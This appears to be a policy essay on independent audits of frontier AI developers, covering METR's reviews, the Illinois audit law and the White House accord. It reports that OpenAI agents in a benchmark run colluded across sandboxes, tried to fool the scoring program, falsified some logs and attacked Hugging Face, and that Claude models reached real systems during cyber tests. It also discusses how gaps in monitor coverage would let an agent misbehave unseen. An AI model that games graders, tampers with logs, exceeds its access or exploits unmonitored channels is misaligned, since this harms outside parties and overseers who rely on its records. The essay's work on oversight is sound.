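| Anthropic's claim, in plain words | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret | Trials in which a model tries to hide a side task from a monitor |
| The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about would do little harm | Incident records, including near misses |
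| A severe hidden tendency to misbehave everywhere is very unlikely | Training records and tests of behaviour |
| A severe hidden tendency that appears only in some situations would do little harm | Tests that closely resemble real use |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misbehaviour | Monitoring logs, access settings, records of code reviews |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from a tendency present everywhere | The same records, and harmless mock attacks on the monitors |
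| Anthropic has considered the right threats | The judgement of independent experts |
| The risk that somebody deliberately builds in a harmful tendency is low | Lists of who can change a model, and approvals for each change |

The claims about safeguards and deliberate tampering depend heavily on baseline controls, while most of the other claims depend on what the models can do and how they behave.

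Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. A more capable model could therefore make the finding false even if every safeguard stayed the same.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The two judgements are compatible. A shopkeeper may be sure that a new cashier won't ruin him, because the till never holds more than $200, without knowing whether the cashier is honest. He would need to know that before giving the cashier the key to the safe.

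Anthropic lists several reasons for doubt among the report's limitations. Its models might be better at acting in secret than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. Some might misbehave only in situations that are hard to find, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In most of these cases, the test results could look the same as those of a safe model, so a finding of low risk would be weak evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues were therefore not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

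Anthropic checks records of its models' work after the fact, and also uses measures that can stop an action beforehand, such as closed test environments and reviews of code changes. The most important finding about baseline controls is that the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the public version, so public readers can't tell how much weaker it is. The monitors might have missed a few odd cases or a whole class of misbehaviour, and these two problems would need very different fixes.

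### More access, fewer published details

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic had announced better terms for future ones. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that Anthropic had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Amodei had pledged in September that embedded evaluators would verify that a company followed its safety practices and would report incidents. Verifying practices in this way is much closer to a control audit than reading a risk report is.

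In November METR published two documents based on wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic should have recognised this in July, and an auditor would next want to know who decided that the threshold had not been crossed, and on what evidence.

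The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing it. In response, METR sensibly published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

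The redactions still make the November assessment hard for readers to judge. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The assessment rested on far better evidence than the October review, which relied on one document. But the public has to take more of it on trust, because METR could publish only the October text uncut.

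Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that similarly strict rules would disqualify METR. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

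METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in March, May, October and November, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. But in the October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic each time it gave a verdict on the overall risk, so nobody knows how either side would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using. Anthropic would then have the strongest reason to redact the review, and METR would have the most to lose from losing access.

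### The break-in at Hugging Face

A test for a specific threat can cause harm if the ordinary controls around it fail. In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

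OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it into giving them a passing mark. The investigators' job was to explain the agents' behaviour rather than to audit OpenAI, but their account makes clear which general controls mattered.

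Isolation failed first. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely), but they shared an internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart. An auditor who inspected each sandbox separately could have approved them all. To test the isolation of the whole system, the auditor would run two harmless agents and check whether either could detect or contact the other.

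The test itself also had faults. Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR notes that it can be hard to tell in advance whether such a task can be solved. A developer could still limit how long an agent keeps trying, and have a person look at any task that no agent has solved honestly.

There was time to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The first message on the main message board dates from the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than fifty agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. An auditor would ask who was watching during those days, what would have alerted them, and whether they had the authority to stop the run without first asking the team that wanted the results.

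The logs were less reliable than they looked because the agents tampered with some of them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, though all the falsification they saw was on a small scale. An agent's own record of its work is poor evidence unless a separate system keeps a copy that the agent can't reach. The records were also incomplete. OpenAI brought the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They still lacked records of a small fraction of the activity, and they had so much text to analyze that they left much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

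The investigation reveals least about incident response. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes, some earlier incidents in training, and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The later compromise is a good reason to examine how well OpenAI contained the first incident. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

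According to The Decoder, METR proposes that in future outside investigators also trace misbehaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address them. That could take weeks or months, compared with the six days investigators spent at OpenAI. Quick first inquiries would still be worthwhile, because the public and the victims need basic facts early.

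### Other tests that reached the real world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar failures, in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

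Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set the search had missed that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic therefore found a gap in its own list by preparing evidence for an outside reviewer, before the reviewer had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but four is a small number. If they had been a random sample of such incidents, the formula used earlier for clean samples would give this 95% upper bound on the share that the search misses:

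1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

The search may be far better than that. Anthropic could test this by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Outside testers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its normal practice but no longer is.

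In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. This is standard because testers want to learn what a model can do at its worst. But it removes a layer of protection just when somebody is asking the model to attack something, so the remaining controls need to be stronger than in ordinary use. Outside bodies that run threat-specific tests should therefore expect questions about their own isolation, logging and emergency procedures.

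### Expert judgement without fixed criteria

Unlike most auditors in the earlier cases, METR's staff know how a model might produce misleading test results, and they have seen records that developers show almost nobody. A SOC 2 auditor who found a complete set of test results might never ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

METR has no agreed standard to judge against. Nobody has defined how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk no longer counts as "low". At Larkspur, by contrast, anyone could count the days again. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

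Most of the reviews also cover particular models at one point in time, but METR has begun to change this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks for the risk that agents inside these companies might operate outside their developers' control. In June, METR (2026) argued for regular assessments of whole companies instead of one-off reviews of models. To establish operating effectiveness, METR would also have to sample each control throughout the period assessed.

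The companies decide what METR can assess. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR admits that awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again affected some of its decisions in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Few auditors are so candid, and the admission is a strong argument for giving investigators a legal right to the evidence, because they would then not have to worry about being invited back.

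METR has come closest to testing a baseline control in a pilot exercise at OpenAI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI claims to have fixed the weaknesses METR found, but that METR has not evaluated this claim.

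An estimate of coverage like this is more useful to an auditor than a general opinion that monitoring is good or bad. Suppose an auditor planted 59 harmless imitations of misbehaviour at random in the monitored traffic over six months, and the monitors caught them all. The 95% upper bound on their miss rate would be 5%. If real misbehaviour were spread evenly over all the traffic, including the part that nobody monitors, the upper bound on the share missed would be much higher:

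with 94% coverage: 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05 ≈ 11%

with 75% coverage: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 29%

An agent that knew which traffic went unmonitored could do its misbehaving there, and the monitors would then miss nearly all of it.

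## Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

METR could examine Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed to it. Illinois will soon require outside audits of developers their size. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. In September six companies promised the White House that they would also hire outside auditors, but that promise is not legally binding.

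### Which developers need an audit

A developer needs an audit if it passes two thresholds. The first is training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would get there in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

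The second is revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that one chamber sent to the other, includes later fine-tuning in the computing total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it and completing the training through fine-tuning.

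The law does not apply to Larkspur because it doesn't train its own model, but the developer of its underlying model probably needs an audit. A start-up with revenue of $40 million and a model above the computing threshold has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not need an audit.

A developer must hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028 or ninety days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The engrossed text sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public might not see a report until 2029.

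### Checking a developer against its own framework

From 2028 a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including how it decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it reviews tests and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it ensures that staff carry all this out.

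The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. To qualify, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

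The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviation. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power. This assessment of internal controls is the part of the law closest to a baseline control check.

Suppose the framework allows the head of safety to stop a release. The auditor needs more than an organisation chart to establish that she can do so in practice. For every release that year, the auditor could check whether she received the test results before the decision and whether anyone overruled her. The auditor could also check who sets her bonus. If she has never delayed a release, there may have been no need to, so the auditor should also find out what happened when she raised a concern.

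The law's main weakness is that the developer writes the criteria. The developer must describe its approach to each matter, but the law sets no minimum standard for most matters. Because the developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" throughout the frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily, and the threat of fines could easily lead to more of them.

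The developer can also change the framework. Suppose the framework forbids any release before the biological tests are finished. The developer deletes that rule on 3 March, releases a model with the tests half done on 4 March, and publishes the new framework with a justification on 2 April. The developer may not have broken any rule, because it has thirty days to publish a material change. A good auditor would still put the three dates in the report.

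"Substantially" and "material" leave room for judgement too. If a developer properly reviewed the risks before nine of its ten releases, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not. Which release it missed matters more than the number, because skipping the review for a small translation model is quite different from skipping it for the company's most capable agent.

One clause could take auditors beyond checking procedure. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor has to compare the developer's public statements with its own records. METR's reviewers did something similar in October when they concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.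 An Illinois auditor who found such a gap would have to decide whether the public account was misleading, which is harder and more useful than confirming that a procedure was followed.

### What falls outside the audit

| Question | Does the Illinois audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Did managers review the risk tests before a release? | Yes, if the framework promises it |
| Can the head of safety stop a release? | Yes, as part of the assessment of internal controls |
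| Who can copy the weights of an unreleased model? | Yes, the framework must cover their security |
| Does the developer assess the risks of models it uses only in-house? | Yes, and it must regularly send the state a summary |
| Did the developer report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours? | Unclear |
| Does the developer delete customers' messages when it promised to? | No |
| Does the model show one shopper another shopper's order? | No |

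The entry on incidents is unclear because the sources describe the audit's scope differently. The engrossed text limits the audit to the section that contains the framework, the public reports on new models and the ban on misleading statements. The deadline for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. But Latham & Watkins and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describe the signed law's audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. Under the narrower wording, an auditor would check the developer's internal process for handling incidents but would not have to check whether the developer reported them to the state on time.

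On either reading, the audit excludes customer data and ordinary misbehaviour, so it would not help Larkspur's auditor find out what the model's developer does with shoppers' messages. The developer could keep the messages for ten years, or train on them in breach of its contract, and still receive a favourable report.

One argument for this limit is that SOC 2 examinations already cover customer data, at least when a company chooses the right categories, whereas hardly anyone audits the controls against catastrophes. Some of the audit work will also apply to customer data. To find out who can copy the weights, an auditor will look at staff accounts, access logs and approvals, and the same login system may protect customers' messages. But the auditor can't conclude that the messages are protected without testing that too, and customers may not realize that an audit of the weights didn't cover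 their messages.

### Access, redactions and fines

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The engrossed text doesn't mention interviews, premises or tests on the models. The EU's rules for platform audits are clearer on this. An Illinois auditor could argue that access to a model is reasonably necessary, but may have to make that case to the developer paying for the audit.

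The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions could conflict with the law's requirement that audits follow generally accepted auditing standards, because auditors normally keep working papers that let a colleague retrace how they reached a conclusion. The parties could solve this by letting the auditor take full notes that stay in a locked room at the developer's office.

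Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

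Under the engrossed text, officials who ask for the report also get the redacted version. If the auditor found that nobody monitors a fifth of the developer's internal agents, the developer could fairly redact which agents those are. But if it also redacted the fraction, the state could not easily tell that it had redacted too much. The report must at least describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, so an auditor could adopt METR's practice of listing the important evidence it was not free to discuss.

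Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Companies can be fined for skipping the audit, breaking the framework or making misleading statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, or $1 million in less than two hours on average, based on a Reuters report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

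Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping one might be no larger than the cost of the audit. Skipping it every year would cost more, and a developer that sells to banks would find it awkward to explain why it had no report. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines. A bad report carries no fine in itself, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its framework, so developers have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

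### California and New York require no audit

Illinois took most of its law from California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit.

Both laws require the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the developer's safeguards. Latham & Watkins point out that the developer must describe its own policy but doesn't have to hire anyone. A developer in California could write that it consults outside experts where appropriate, consult one of them once, and face little legal risk. Illinois also copied this requirement, but an auditor there will check whether the consultation took place.

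California's earlier start should improve the first Illinois audits, because by 2028 developers will have two years of frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports from California for auditors to sample. However, an Illinois auditor may have to persuade developers to hand over the older records.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial could uncover missing records while there is still time to start keeping them. It would also let a developer find out how strict an audit firm is before choosing it for the required audit.

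### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases at length, sets out four layers of controls and audits:

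- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives everyone's reports

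Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the mention of unintended access followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

The design is sensible and resembles what Gomez and colleagues recommend, with checks inside and outside the company and a reporting line to the board. It focuses the auditor's work on controls rather than the model's test scores. Like the Illinois law, though, it mainly covers severe threats and leaves out customer data.

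Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This covers the controls' operating effectiveness but not necessarily their design. If a company intends to review one in a hundred of its agents' transcripts and does so, the control operates as intended, even if a reviewer would need to read half the transcripts to have a fair chance of catching a rare kind of misbehaviour. A conscientious auditor would point this out, but the company could reply that it is outside the scope of the audit. Illinois requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which gives the auditor stronger grounds for raising problems with their design.

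The internal team both checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed, so it may end up assessing its own repairs. The outside auditor should therefore retest a sample of the problems the team has marked as solved.

### A promise without force

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who helped negotiate enforceable security agreements with companies, analysed the accord's wording for the Council on Foreign Relations. He notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and says a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove them false. The word "will" appears only where the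 companies promise to meet regularly about standards. Martin finds the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

The accord compels nobody, as Martin says, but its text is a little firmer than he suggests, because it states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor would have broken a public promise, and journalists could report it. They could do much less about a signatory that hired a weak auditor, because the accord sets no standard for the auditor's work.

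| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an auditor | Developers above both thresholds | The six signatories |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the framework and related duties, and internal controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Undefined |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result | Undefined |
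| Competence | Demonstrated, with experience of using experts in frontier safety | Undefined |
| Publication | Redacted report within thirty days | Undefined |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

Neither the law nor the accord specifies a level of assurance, so two auditors could both conclude that the controls work while relying on very different amounts of evidence.

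### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's task force. According to Stan, they agreed that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

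These dates make part of the promise testable, since anyone can ask on 1 January who the auditors are. But there is no date for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies must monitor how models behave in undefined "critical areas" and that they have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards.

The companies hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing the criteria. Some auditors will probably advise on the standards in January. Their advice might improve the standards, but they would then be judging controls against rules they had helped to write. An auditor could avoid this by commenting only on whether a proposed standard is precise enough to test, and leaving the company to decide what the standard should require.

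The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It therefore can't compel much. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could write shared criteria faster than a legislature, and one shared standard would be better than six private ones. However, the companies under audit would have a large say in it. American accountants largely policed their own audits of listed companies until Enron collapsed, after which Congress created the PCAOB.

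### Federal law could replace the Illinois audit

Illinois's engrossed text would let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's requirements, if the state has approved that document. Its requirements on incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits must be at least roughly as strict as the state's. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because its four layers don't include reporting incidents to any government.

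A federal statute might follow the accord, which says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week. Trump had just signed an executive order that, according to Latham & Watkins, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A voluntary review before release would do little to replace a yearly audit of whether a company follows its rules.

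Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Congress could override the law without passing an equivalent. Developers therefore have some reason to delay spending on preparations for 2028, but the records an auditor would want are worth keeping anyway.

### Who may audit

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, says the accord's critical gap is that it does not cover auditors. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls under review. She also asks what happens when an evaluator finds a serious weakness and the developer disputes it or presses for a narrower scope. Her remedy includes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods,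 independent review of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

The stricter entry rules Desai proposes could keep out newer groups that know more about frontier models. But her criticism is valid even without those rules, because the accord does not prohibit an auditor from owning shares in the company it audits.

Illinois does rule that out, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. But its test covers only financial ties, so it would not disqualify an auditor whose staff have close friends at AI companies, as some of METR's do. The engrossed text also doesn't mention consulting, so a firm could perhaps design a developer's release procedure and audit it a few months later, unless its consulting fees count as a "financial interest". Illinois could easily adopt the EU's limits on selling other services and on how long a developer may keep the same auditor.

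Illinois requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. It suggests that firms that do SOC 2 or cybersecurity work could learn what they need in time for 2028.

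Suppose two organisations bid to audit a developer. One is an accounting firm that has tested controls for decades and has hired two former model evaluators as contractors. It might accept a full folder of test results without checking whether the tests were sound. The other is a research nonprofit that knows how a model might recognise a test and behave well for it, but has never drawn a sample from a complete list of releases, so it might spend three weeks examining the model and miss a release that skipped its review. A joint team would be better than either, as long as the technical staff can put their disagreements in the final report.

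The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. The Illinois audit is open to the second objection, since far more people will suffer from a leaked conversation or a bad decision than from an engineered virus. Legislators can reply that the virus would be far worse. The Center adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. This limits what licensing auditors can achieve. A state can examine accountants because the profession broadly agrees on how to audit accounts, but it would struggle to write an exam on how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. It could already test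 whether candidates know how to draw a sample, trace an approval and recognise a conflict of interest.

Two other states, California and Virginia, have focused first on the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would check developers. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organisations and recommend a bill, which legislators may consider early in 2027. The coalition advised lawmakers on some of these measures and supports them.

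A register tells the public which auditors are in business and lets the state strike them off, but it doesn't necessarily require them to prove some competence first, as a licence normally does. The usefulness of California's register will depend on what applicants must show and whether the state removes firms that do poor work. The coalition also describes the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as the only generally recognised one, and says that states are using it as a baseline. This description leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors already use.

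Illinois requires an audit but has no list of approved auditors, while California will have a list but doesn't require frontier developers to hire anyone on it. Illinois could accept registration in California as partial evidence of an auditor's competence, and California's rule might apply anyway to audits carried out at developers' offices there. Little of this is likely to be ready in time for the auditors that the six companies have promised to hire this month, so the companies will decide for themselves who is qualified.
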